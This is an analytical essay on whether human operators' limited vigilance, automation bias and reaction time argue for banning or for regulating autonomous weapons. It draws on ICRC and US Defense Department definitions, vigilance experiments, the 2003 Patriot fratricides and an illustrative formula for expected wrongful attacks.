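# Vigilance limits as an argument for banning or for regulating autonomous weapons

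## Supervised autonomous weapons and the problem of attention

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, and they usually put a person at a screen who can stop the weapon if it goes wrong. Many proposals for controlling autonomous weapons rely on that person. But psychologists have found that people in other jobs who watch a mostly reliable machine get worse at noticing its rare errors. Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about what this finding implies for autonomous weapons.

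In an invented case that stays close to existing hardware, an operator sits in a vehicle well behind a front line and watches six loitering munitions. These weapons circle over an area until they find a target, then dive into it and explode. The six are searching for enemy air-defence radars. Each compares the radio signals it picks up with a stored signature and attacks when it finds a match. The operator's console shows a map, a status line for each munition, and a camera picture from whichever munition the operator selects. The shift lasts four hours. A dive takes about twenty seconds, and for most of that time the operator can press a key to make the munition pull away. Nearly every attack is correct. In the fourth hour, one munition turns towards a civilian airfield's radar, whose signal resembles the stored signature.

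An attack can be a mistake even when the munition works correctly. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains why in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), using anti-radar loitering weapons as its example. Such a weapon can detect the right signature every time, but its consequences are still unpredictable because the user does not know which radar it will attack, when or where, or whether civilians will be nearby. Suppose the radar in the fourth hour is a real military one after all, but a bus full of evacuees is parked beside it. Everything on the console would look normal, so the operator could find a reason to stop only by looking at the scene.

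### Approval, veto and no supervision

The six munitions are autonomous weapons even though someone is watching them. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", including those that an operator can override. The ICRC likewise defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, and the ICRC notes that existing autonomous weapons generally run on simple rule-based software.

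These terms are not always used consistently. International talks have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons with operator-supervised ones. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, prefer to ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. What happens when the operator does nothing matters most for the problem of attention.

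In the case described, the attack goes ahead. The operator has a veto and can stop an attack that will otherwise happen. Under real-time supervision, a person watches an autonomous weapon as it operates and can stop it. Much of the literature calls this human-on-the-loop control.

A munition can instead be set to keep circling after it finds a match until the operator presses a key. The key press is an approval, meaning that the attack does not go ahead without it. This is usually called human-in-the-loop control, and if the operator really chooses each target, the US directive would class the munition as semi-autonomous. An operator who has stopped paying attention will then delay a legitimate attack, whereas under a veto the same lapse lets a mistaken attack go ahead. Approval can still fail, because an operator who has pressed the key two hundred times may press it again without looking.

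Supervision ends if the operator launches the munitions and leaves, or if enemy jamming cuts the radio link. Any control people have over the weapon then comes from choices they made earlier, such as the limits they set before launch on its targets, area, duration and number of attacks.

The same hardware can often work in more than one of these ways. Some states have border sentry guns that identify and select people as targets but need a human's authorisation to fire. The ICRC notes that manufacturers have offered versions that can attack autonomously. A software upgrade could be enough to make a remote-controlled weapon autonomous.

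The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute surveyed 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting, and 49 of them met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The ICRC wrote in 2019 that almost all existing autonomous weapons had a human supervisor in real time. Most of them also stayed in one place, ran in autonomous mode for limited periods and attacked objects such as incoming rockets, often at sea or around military bases, where few civilians were at risk. A supervisor in those conditions has a fairly simple scene to understand. The operator of the loitering munitions has to watch six moving viewpoints for four hours, over ground where civilians live.

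### How a supervisor misses an error

The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare signals as a watch goes on. Suppose the console shows a small amber mark when the match between a radar and the stored signature is weak. Half an hour into the shift, the operator would probably have noticed it. After three and a half uneventful hours, the mark appears beside the fifth munition, and the operator, who is awake and facing the screen, misses it. This can happen without laziness or bad training; experiments have found the decrement in people who were trying to do well.

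Complacency means checking a machine too little because it has usually been right. Early in the shift the operator opened the camera picture for every dive, but after thirty correct dives the operator has stopped. It is hard to call this stupid, since the thirty checks found no errors and each one took attention away from five other munitions. But nobody has selected the camera on the fifth munition, which is pointing at a runway and a passenger terminal.

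An operator who does open the picture can still go wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The operator sees an airport terminal in the picture but goes with the console's label, "air-defence radar", perhaps reasoning that the enemy has moved a battery onto the airfield. The ICRC uses "automation bias" more broadly, to mean placing too much confidence in an autonomous machine, which would include complacency. The narrower usage is worth keeping because a sharper camera picture might help an operator who looks and misjudges, but not one who never opens it.

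Situation awareness means knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Even a vigilant and sceptical operator can lack it. Suppose an operator has spent the past minute closely watching the second munition when the fifth begins its dive. The operator sees the alert at once but has lost track of the fifth munition, which crossed a river ten minutes ago into the district with the airfield. To judge the attack, the operator must first work out where the munition is and what is around it, as it dives. Each munition added to the operator's screen makes this harder, however well the individual munitions perform.

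The ICRC lists a further problem, the "moral buffer", in which the operator shifts responsibility onto the machine as though it were a legitimate authority. An operator may be fully attentive and suspect that the target is wrong, yet not intervene because the system chose it.

These failures would be difficult to tell apart afterwards, because in each case the console's log would show an alert followed by twenty seconds without a key press.

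### When there is too little time

A fully alert operator can also fail to stop a strike in time. If the munition can no longer pull away in the last three seconds of its twenty-second dive, the operator has seventeen seconds to stop it. Noticing the dive might take two seconds, bringing up the camera three, working out what the picture shows eight, deciding four, and getting the command to the munition one, for a total of eighteen. The munition would then hit the airfield even though the operator did nothing wrong.

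The numbers are illustrative, but any veto works only if a person can notice, understand, decide and act between the first warning and the point of no return. Practice can shorten some of these steps, but they all take longer if a second munition dives at the same moment.

The ICRC says a supervisor must have situation awareness, enough time to intervene and a means of doing so, such as a permanent communication link. It also reports that supervised air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before operators had time to deactivate the weapons. Interrupting a weapon abruptly can be more dangerous than interrupting it later, for example when a munition breaks off its dive over a town and still has to come down somewhere.

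The US directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Because this requirement applies to the design, a weapon could formally meet it even if its operators, late in a shift, seldom managed to step in in time.

Lack of time and lack of attention are separate problems, and evidence of one is not necessarily evidence of the other. Two minutes' warning instead of twenty seconds would give an alert operator enough time to act, but it would do little for one who no longer checks.

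### The legal rules and the parties

The debate takes place largely in the terms of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing the conduct of armed conflict. Three of its rules matter most:

- **Distinction** requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The attack on the civilian airfield's radar raises this rule.
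- **Proportionality** forbids an attack that the attacker expects to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The military radar with the bus beside it raises this one.
- **Precautions in attack** require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to take all feasible steps to limit civilian harm. The rule includes a duty to cancel or suspend an attack in some circumstances.

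People bear these legal duties. In 2019 governments agreed at the United Nations that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*). If a state relies on the operator at the console to meet part of its legal duties, how long the operator can stay attentive affects whether the state meets them.

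The forum for that agreement was a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon and whose members decide by consensus. In November 2026 the treaty's members gave the group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, but put off deciding whether it will be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The group's chair had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in an April 2026 text.

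Two other phrases compete with that one. Article 36, a London-based NGO that works on the harm weapons cause, introduced "meaningful human control", the standard that humans must have real and not just nominal control over individual attacks. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording may change, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive in June 2026, due within 90 days.

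None of the three phrases makes clear whether a tired person with a veto is enough. Proposals that do address intervention vary. In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, the lawyer Elliot Winter describes a range from an ability to cancel or suspend attacks, through "sufficient time" to intervene, to direct control "at all times". The UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president have jointly asked for "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation". The attention problem puts in doubt whether supervision can be "effective" and intervention "timely", and their request depends on both.

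Suppose the doubt is justified, and supervisors like the one at the console will often fail to stop a mistaken attack. If acceptable use depends on a person who can stop mistakes, and people cannot do that dependably, one conclusion is that states should ban the weapons that need such a person. Another is to keep the supervisor and require better design. Six munitions may be too many for one operator, while two may be manageable. The shift could also be shorter and the warning earlier, and the army could be required to show in trials that its operators catch planted errors.

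The remaining conclusion is that control should be judged by the limits set before launch, not by real-time supervision. On that view, the main failure in the case came before the shift began, when someone sent anti-radar munitions to search for four hours over a district with a civilian airfield. Some people hold this view because they want to let weapons operate without a supervisor who adds little, and others because they think tight limits on place and time would restrain armed forces more than a supervisor's veto ever has.

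## What experiments show about people who watch automated systems

Psychologists have studied people doing something like the console operator's job since the 1940s, though seldom with weapons involved. In some experiments they measure how people's performance changes over a long watch. In others they give people advice from a machine, some of it wrong, and count how often people follow the wrong advice. People can follow bad advice in the first minute of a shift, so experiments on advice are not evidence of a vigilance decrement, although participants in the weapons debate often cite them that way.

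### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, Allied airmen watched radar scopes on long flights over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips that indicated German U-boats. According to *Workload Transition*, a book from the National Academies Press, these observers were well trained and clearly motivated, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched, and submarines went undetected. At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory, using his Clock Test in place of the radar display. A pointer moved round in steps, and the watcher had to report the occasional double step.

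Mackworth reported in 1948 that people detected fewer signals as a watch went on, with a clear decline after the first half-hour. He later found the same decline with sounds as well as visual signals. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the 75 years of research that followed, reports that a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive made no difference, which is a problem for any army that relies mainly on ordering its operators to stay alert.

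In 1963 the psychologists Jerison and Pickett plotted results from three laboratories together. In each, about 30 signals an hour appeared where the watchers knew to look on the display. In one laboratory, the share of signals detected fell from about 85% to about 75%. In the other two, it started at around 70% and ended slightly above 50%, after 80 minutes in one case and two hours in the other.

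The weaker groups missed about three signals in ten when they were fresh and nearly five in ten by the end. Most of those later misses would have happened at the start too, so shorter shifts could have prevented only the rest. These people also had a signal to find about every two minutes, whereas the operator of the loitering munitions might go weeks without seeing a mistaken attack.

### Sensitivity and criterion

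A watcher can start missing signals because they have become harder to tell from everything else, or because the watcher now wants more evidence before reporting one. From the early 1960s, psychologists used signal detection theory to distinguish between these explanations.

Suppose each dive gives the operator some impression of how wrong it looks. Mistaken dives look more wrong on average, but some correct dives look odd and some mistaken ones look normal. The operator presses the key when the impression passes a threshold, called the response criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from mistaken dives and the average from correct ones, measured in standard deviations.

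Sensitivity can be worked out from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of mistaken dives that the operator stops. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct dives that the operator stops. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

In an invented example, an operator stops 84% of mistaken dives and 2.3% of correct ones (false alarms) early in the shift, which gives a d′ of 1 − (−2), or 3. Three hours later the operator stops only 50% of mistaken dives. If false alarms have also dropped, to about 0.1%, d′ is 0 − (−3), which is still 3. The operator can tell correct dives from mistaken ones as well as before but has become more reluctant to interfere. If false alarms have stayed at 2.3%, d′ has fallen to 2, and the operator has become worse at telling them apart.

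What an army could do about the misses depends on their cause. Different orders or incentives might shift an operator's threshold for reporting a signal, but they would do little for an operator who can no longer tell signals from non-signals.

### Why people miss rare signals more often

The same theory explains why rarity is a problem in itself, even for someone who is wide awake. If mistaken dives are very rare, then a dive that looks slightly wrong is still probably a correct one. An operator who wants to make as few errors as possible should therefore demand strong evidence before stopping anything. Measured in standard deviations above the average correct dive, the best threshold is

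d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the share of dives that are mistaken. With a d′ of 3, an operator using this threshold would catch 93% of mistaken dives if half of all dives were mistaken. If one in a hundred were mistaken, the same operator would catch about 49%, and if one in a thousand were, about 21%. Nothing has happened to the operator's eyesight or effort in these cases.

The formula gives equal weight to wrongly stopping an attack and wrongly permitting one. Few people would accept that when the target is a civilian airfield. If wrongly permitting an attack counts as a hundred times worse, the operator in the one-in-a-hundred case should use a much lower threshold and would again catch about 93% of mistaken attacks. But that operator would also stop nearly 7% of correct attacks, and a commander might not accept this for long.

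In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. *The vigilance decrement* reports that when targets were more common, people detected a higher proportion of them and also raised more false alarms. Over time on the task, detections and false alarms both tended to fall, while people's ability to tell targets from non-targets stayed level.

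Part of the vigilance decrement may come from people learning how rare the signals are. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found that participants at first overestimated how often targets would appear, then reported fewer, closer to the true rate. An operator who has just trained on exercises with many planted errors might likewise expect too many at first, then report fewer over a month in which the munitions make none.

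Researchers still disagree about how much of the decline is lost sensitivity. In the 1960s and 1970s, most attributed the decline mainly to a stricter criterion. See and colleagues challenged that view in 1995 with a meta-analysis of 138 conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity usually fell during the watch, with an average effect size of 0.73. Thomson and colleagues replied in 2016 that many modern tasks are so easy that people hardly ever raise a false alarm. False alarms then have little room to fall, so a stricter criterion shows up mainly as fewer hits and looks like lost sensitivity.

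Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For some participants, they included words for other animals to tempt them into false alarms. When they compared only the responses to the targets and these tempting words, participants' criterion for responding had shifted, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell the two apart, had not fallen.

Jerison and Pickett suggested in 1963 that the watcher may also sometimes not be attending at all. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani found evidence for all three causes: lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. When another group applied their method to a larger set of data, the apparent loss of sensitivity turned out to be lapses. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover every case and that it would be a mistake to rule out lost sensitivity altogether. Researchers on all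 sides accept that detections fall, but they disagree about the cause.

### Long watches over simulated drones

An operator supervising six munitions does more than watch a pointer, so results from experiments with clocks and disks may not apply. Switching between tasks might rest tired parts of the mind. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, tested this with 131 psychology students at the University of Central Florida. After about an hour's training, each student spent two hours in charge of four simulated drones, with a deliberately light load of about two small tasks a minute.

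In the task closest to an attack decision, the student saw a still picture of two to seven tanks. Friendly and enemy tanks differed slightly in dimensions and gun barrel length. Software drew red squares around the tanks it classified as enemies and recommended for or against authorising the strike. The student had 20 seconds to confirm the recommendation or choose the other option, and faced 60 of these decisions over the two hours. The software was right 86.7% of the time for about half the students and 60% of the time for the rest.

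With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tank decisions held fairly steady for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and then recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. At its lowest, between 90 and 105 minutes, it was about two standard deviations below its starting level. With the more reliable software, the decline was smaller and lasted about half an hour in the second half of the session. The students kept up their performance much better on an easier task, counting green diamonds on a map. After 45 minutes, they also let more pictures on both tasks expire without opening them.

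Wohleber et al. point out that declines in vigilance in the laboratory mostly appear within 20 to 30 minutes, so work of this kind may be less vulnerable over short periods than the older research suggests. The students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, so their recovery at the end probably reflected a final effort. If so, at least some of the earlier decline was due to lost motivation.

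Over the two hours, the students became less accurate and less trusting of the software. They relied on it less for the tank decisions, though the researchers had expected tired students to rely on it more. Relative to its actual accuracy, they tended to rely on it too much at the beginning and too little by the end. Wohleber et al. suggest that checking the software's recommendations had come to feel like one more task, and that tired students coped by ignoring the software. This counts against the common picture of an operator who trusts the machine more as the shift goes on.

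Having something to do may help people stay vigilant. Wohleber et al. describe an earlier drone simulation in which people became less likely to detect threat warnings over 32 minutes. In a follow-up, participants could use the mouse to destroy threats they spotted, and the decline disappeared. A supervisor with a veto can also act, but uses the veto only when something has gone wrong, which doesn't happen on most shifts.

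Real shifts can be much longer and less eventful than this. MIT News reports that operators of the US Air Force's Predator drone worked shifts of up to 12 hours and spent most of the time watching and waiting. Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) tried to reproduce that boredom in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. Their participants supervised several simulated uncrewed vehicles for four hours. Software scheduled the vehicles, sometimes imperfectly, and needed human input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the condition. New Atlas reports that participants could order a vehicle to fire on hostile targets, earned points for destroying them, and were needed only 5% of the time.

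On average, the participants were distracted for almost half of the four hours, and they became less able to keep their attention on the task. But distraction was only loosely related to performance. The best performer paid attention for most of the session. The runner-up scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for nearly a third of it, and had settled into a routine of looking back at regular intervals. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time. The abstract also reports that reaction times "generally decreased", which, taken literally, means that people responded faster as their attention drifted.

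Mastracchio and colleagues concluded that people can manage boredom by switching their attention efficiently. That seems right for a system that needs help every half-hour. It is less reassuring for a munition that dives for twenty seconds, because someone who looks up every few minutes would miss most dives unless an alarm sounded. An alarm helps only if the system can identify which dives need attention. If it sounds for every dive, correct or not, it becomes another signal the operator can get used to.

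### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias can occur without a long shift. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored gauges while doing a tracking task. An automated aid told them what to do and was sometimes wrong. Of 40 participants, 39 followed wrong instructions, even though they could have checked other evidence that contradicted the aid. The 39 is the number of people who followed wrong instructions, not the share of wrong instructions they followed, though Cummings says participants almost always went along with the aid.

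In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, the lawyer Antonio Coco (2023) draws on the same research to explain that people with an automated aid did better than people without one when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong, although they were free to ignore it. Complacency grows as a machine becomes more reliable and as people have less to do themselves. Both conditions hold for someone supervising a reliable autonomous weapon.

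This research compares people who have a machine's help with people who do not, and shows that a machine can make a person's judgment worse. It does not show whether a supervisor improves a machine's attacks, which anyone deciding whether to keep a supervisor needs to know.

Cummings has also studied automation bias in a weapons scenario. The US Navy's newer Tomahawk cruise missiles can change target in flight, so somebody has to supervise them and decide how to use them as the situation changes. Cummings and Guerlain worked on an interface for that job, looking for tasks that software could take over and tasks that it should not. In Cummings's test, operators using such an interface were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong.

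That summary comes from *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, which does not give the size of the drop. Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who campaign on autonomous weapons, wrote the guidelines for governments at the UN talks. He ranks forms of human control and uses the Tomahawk result to reject one in which the computer picks a target and a person approves it.

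Cummings's operators were allocating missiles, not judging whether something a computer had picked out was a lawful target. It would be surprising if the bias vanished when the question got harder, but the experiment did not test that, and it did not test a veto. Sharkey rejects short vetoes too, mainly because people under time pressure suppress doubt and accept what they are shown. His example is the 2003 Patriot fratricides, the field case that writers on this subject cite most often.

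Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and reported it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had either seven or ten seconds to answer.

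In most test rounds, the person answered, saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep the first answer or switch. The text described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

People switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure understates how often they gave in to contradicting advice, because in many rounds the advice agreed with their first answer. If right and wrong advice were equally common, as the design suggests, the advice would have contradicted the first answer about half the time, and people would have switched in roughly 46% of those rounds.

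Horowitz and Kahn's main finding was that a little knowledge of AI seems to have made people more willing to defer to it, while extensive knowledge made them less willing. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. Among people who received advice from an AI, the estimated chance of switching answers was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% at the top. Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

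Dropping a wrong answer for good advice is sensible, so switching alone does not show automation bias. An appendix partly addresses this by looking at people who had done badly in practice and counting only switches that corrected or introduced an error. About half of these switches were corrections among people with the least AI background, which is no better than chance, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. This offers some support for teaching operators about AI, though people who already know more about it may differ in other ways.

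The experiment cannot measure the effect of fatigue, because its ten rounds last only a few seconds each. Respondents also had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas the operator with the loitering munitions usually sees the console's assessment of a target before forming one, and might find it harder to disagree. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) comes closer to real operations, with case studies that include US Army and Navy air defence. Case studies can show how training and organisation shape trust in a system, but unlike a controlled experiment, they cannot isolate the effect of hours on watch.

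### From volunteers to weapons crews

Students and survey respondents differ from trained crews, and it is hard to say in which direction this distorts the results. Crews know their equipment and know that their mistakes may kill people. Cummings reports that people made fewer automation-bias errors in simulated flights when they had to justify their decisions, and a crew that expects an inquiry might also take more care. But the radar observers over the Bay of Biscay had lapses despite their training and motivation, and Coco notes that researchers have found automation bias in airline pilots as well as novices. Real watches often include breaks, which help, but some last three times as long as the longest of these experiments. The simulated machines also made far more mistakes than an army would presumably tolerate in a weapon, and people are worse at catching rarer mistakes. The students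 who judged tanks approved or refused strikes, and the survey respondents decided whether to change an answer. The biggest difference from real use is that neither experiment tested a veto in which an attack goes ahead unless somebody acts. Few studies have, so most claims about vetoes over force are inferred from other tasks.

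## The argument from poor supervision, premise by premise

The case for banning autonomous weapons and the case for regulating them often start from the same three claims:

1. Autonomous weapons will sometimes select wrong targets.
2. The safeguard against this is a human supervisor who can stop the attack.
3. Supervisors often fail to notice a wrong attack, to decide to stop it, or to stop it in time.

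If all three premises are true, human supervision is a weaker safeguard than it looks, but they are no reason to prefer a ban to better design or limits set before launch.

### How well the claims hold up

Few people dispute that the weapons will make mistakes. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that accidents in complex, tightly connected systems are rare but become inevitable with enough use. One of his examples is the Patriot, a US air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The case shows that a weapon can correctly identify nearly everything it detects and still be wrong in a large share of its attacks. The two shootdowns were 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements, but coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the batteries may have had millions of chances to mistake one for a threat.

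Most existing autonomous weapons stay in one place and attack only objects, so the supervisor is not their only safeguard. Still, the ICRC treats supervision with the ability to intervene as an absolute minimum, and people watching weapons have sometimes prevented disasters. Scharre recounts a case from NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. A US F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at coordinates where they expected a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds from impact, the picture from the weapon's nose camera cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered it into an empty field. People hope a supervisor would intervene in the same way, but this officer was flying the weapon by hand and had little opportunity to lose attention.

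Most of the evidence that supervisors often fail comes from laboratories. The Patriot shootdowns, the field evidence usually cited, fit this claim imperfectly because neither involved a supervisor who missed a chance to veto an attack through inattention. In the first, the system misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly also failed, and the operator accepted the classification and authorised the shot. The Tornado's crew would have survived if the operator had done nothing, so the failure was in approving the attack, which is good evidence of automation bias. In the second, the battery falsely detected a ballistic missile. The operator brought the system to "ready", either unaware or forgetting that it was in automatic mode, and it fired and hit a US Navy F/A-18. This case shows how easily an operator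 can lose track of what a machine is about to do.

Scharre also points out that the crews halted the system once they saw it going wrong. He thinks a Patriot that nobody could stop might have shot down many more friendly aircraft. A supervisor who fails to prevent the first mistake may still prevent later ones.

### The missing premise

The argument for a ban needs the further premise that no training, shift pattern, display or warning time would make supervisors dependable enough. Supporters of a ban must also show that no other safeguard could do the supervisor's job adequately, because otherwise states could keep the weapons and rely on that safeguard instead. Showing that accidents can never be eliminated does not help much, because that is true of every weapon.

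The case for regulating design needs the opposite premise, that better equipment and working conditions can fix the failure, or enough of it. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defensive systems that have to react faster. Whether five seconds would help depends on what the operator has to do in that time. In the example of the twenty-second dive, the operator needed two seconds to notice and three to bring up the camera, so the five seconds would run out just as the picture appeared.

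The remaining possibility is that another safeguard can replace the supervisor. Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who has studied automation, takes this view in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). She thinks people control an offensive weapon most meaningfully by deciding in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions. She considers it a poor form of control to ask someone to abort a strike in its last moments, under stress and with too much information. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, similarly argues that human control works best when people exercise it throughout the targeting process.

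These added premises concern particular weapons in particular places, so they may hold in some cases and not in others. Better design might let an operator adequately supervise two munitions over a desert but not twenty over a city. Someone could therefore consistently favour a ban on some autonomous weapons, design rules for others, and strict limits before launch for both.

### Counting wrongful attacks

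A small formula helps to show how much depends on the supervisor's attention:

Expected wrongful attacks = N × e × (1 − n × d × s)

Here N is the number of attacks the weapons would make if nobody interfered, and e is the machine's error rate, the share of those attacks that are wrong. For a wrong attack, n is the probability that the supervisor notices it, d is the probability that a supervisor who has noticed it decides to stop it, and s is the probability that a supervisor who has decided to stop it does so in time. The product of n, d and s is the probability that the veto works, so the expression in brackets is the probability that a wrong attack goes ahead.

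*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into similar steps: monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. The formula is cruder, but its steps can fail for the reasons already described. The vigilance decrement lowers n. Automation bias mostly lowers d, and so does hesitation. *Reentering the Loop*, a military-law commentary from the Lieber Institute, describes how people may doubt their own judgment when it conflicts with a system that is usually more accurate than they are. A short dive or a slow radio link lowers s.

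The error rate also has to include attacks that are wrong even though the machine identified its target correctly, like the one on the military radar with the bus beside it.

The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon. In every row with a supervisor, d is 1, which means a supervisor who notices a wrong attack always decides to stop it.

| Situation | N | e | n | s | Expected wrongful attacks |
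|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 200 | 1% | – | – | 2.0 |
| Fresh supervisor | 200 | 1% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Tired supervisor | 200 | 1% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Tired supervisor, more warning | 200 | 1% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| Tired supervisor, more accurate weapon | 200 | 0.5% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Tired supervisor, fewer attacks | 20 | 1% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

When the supervisor tires and n falls from 0.8 to 0.6, expected wrongful attacks rise from 1.2 to 1.4, or one more for every thousand attacks. Half of the supervisor's attempts to stop an attack come too late, so even a supervisor who noticed everything would let through one wrongful attack in the 200 on average. A tired supervisor with more warning would let through slightly fewer, 0.92.

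The vigilance decrement matters most for weapons that give the supervisor plenty of time. If every stop came in time (s = 1), the same fall in attention would double the number of wrongful attacks, from 0.4 to 0.8. The decrement hardly matters for a weapon that fires within a second of finding a target, because even a perfectly attentive person takes about half a second to act on a problem after seeing it, according to Cummings's *Technology and Society* article. Scharre compares such cases to speed chess, in which a human partner adds nothing to a computer and may introduce errors.

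Halving the machine's error rate brings the expected total down from 1.4 to 0.7. The formula can fairly be criticized for treating e and n as independent, since the supervisor will get worse as mistakes become rarer. But even if the more accurate weapon made its supervisor completely useless, the total would be 1.0, still below 1.4.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the error rate, e, in advance. An army can measure it in trials, but the worst failures may come from conditions that the trials left out. Scharre's example is eight F-22 fighters whose computers shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed what crossing it would do to the software. Suppose the munitions have a 1% error rate in trials and a 10% error rate in combat. The tired supervisor would then prevent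 six wrongful attacks out of 200 instead of the expected 0.6. Much of the value of having a supervisor is protection against this kind of surprise.

Capping the number of attacks at 20 has the largest effect in the table, but it reduces wrongful attacks only by reducing the total number of attacks. Each attack still has a 0.7% chance of being wrong. If the commander makes the other 180 attacks with artillery instead, any mistakes in those belong in the comparison too. Limits set before launch can also lower the error rate. For example, keeping the munitions out of the district with the civilian airfield removes a likely source of error, so e falls as well as N.

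The supervisor will also stop some correct attacks by mistake. If this happens to 5% of the 198 correct attacks, about 10 will fail. The tired supervisor prevents 0.6 wrongful attacks over the same period, so the army loses more than 16 correct attacks for each wrongful one it avoids. That loss may be minor if the munition can climb and try again, but it could be very serious if the weapon was intercepting a missile on its way to a ship.

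Even supervisors who never tire have less to contribute as machines improve. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, modelled a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and a rational operator who combines its classification with separate information. They measured the operator's responsibility by the share of uncertainty about whether an attack happens that remains once the machine's classification is known. In their numerical example, this share dropped below 20% once the machine's sensitivity was more than twice the operator's. It measures influence and is a poor guide to safety, since an operator who decided every attack by tossing a coin would score 100%. But the result suggests that an alert person with full authority can have very little effect on what a good machine attacks.

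### Correlated errors, unequal harms and riskier use

The formula assumes that errors are independent. But real weapons of the same type run the same software, and Scharre worries that one flaw could make a whole fleet fail at once, whereas thousands of soldiers are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flaw makes all 200 attacks wrong, and a 99% chance that none are wrong. Without a supervisor, the expected number of wrong attacks is still two, but the actual number will be either zero or 200. If the attacks come one after another, a supervisor who sees the first go wrong can ground the remaining munitions, so the veto prevents far more wrong attacks than the formula implies. It may not prevent any if all the attacks come within a minute.

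The supervisor can also share the machine's error. A NASA paper, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, explains that adding backups cannot bring the risk of total failure below the risk of a single event that disables them all. Suppose one of the two expected wrong attacks comes from an outdated map that the operator's console also uses. More attention or time would not help the operator catch that error, so the expected number of wrong attacks could not fall below one.

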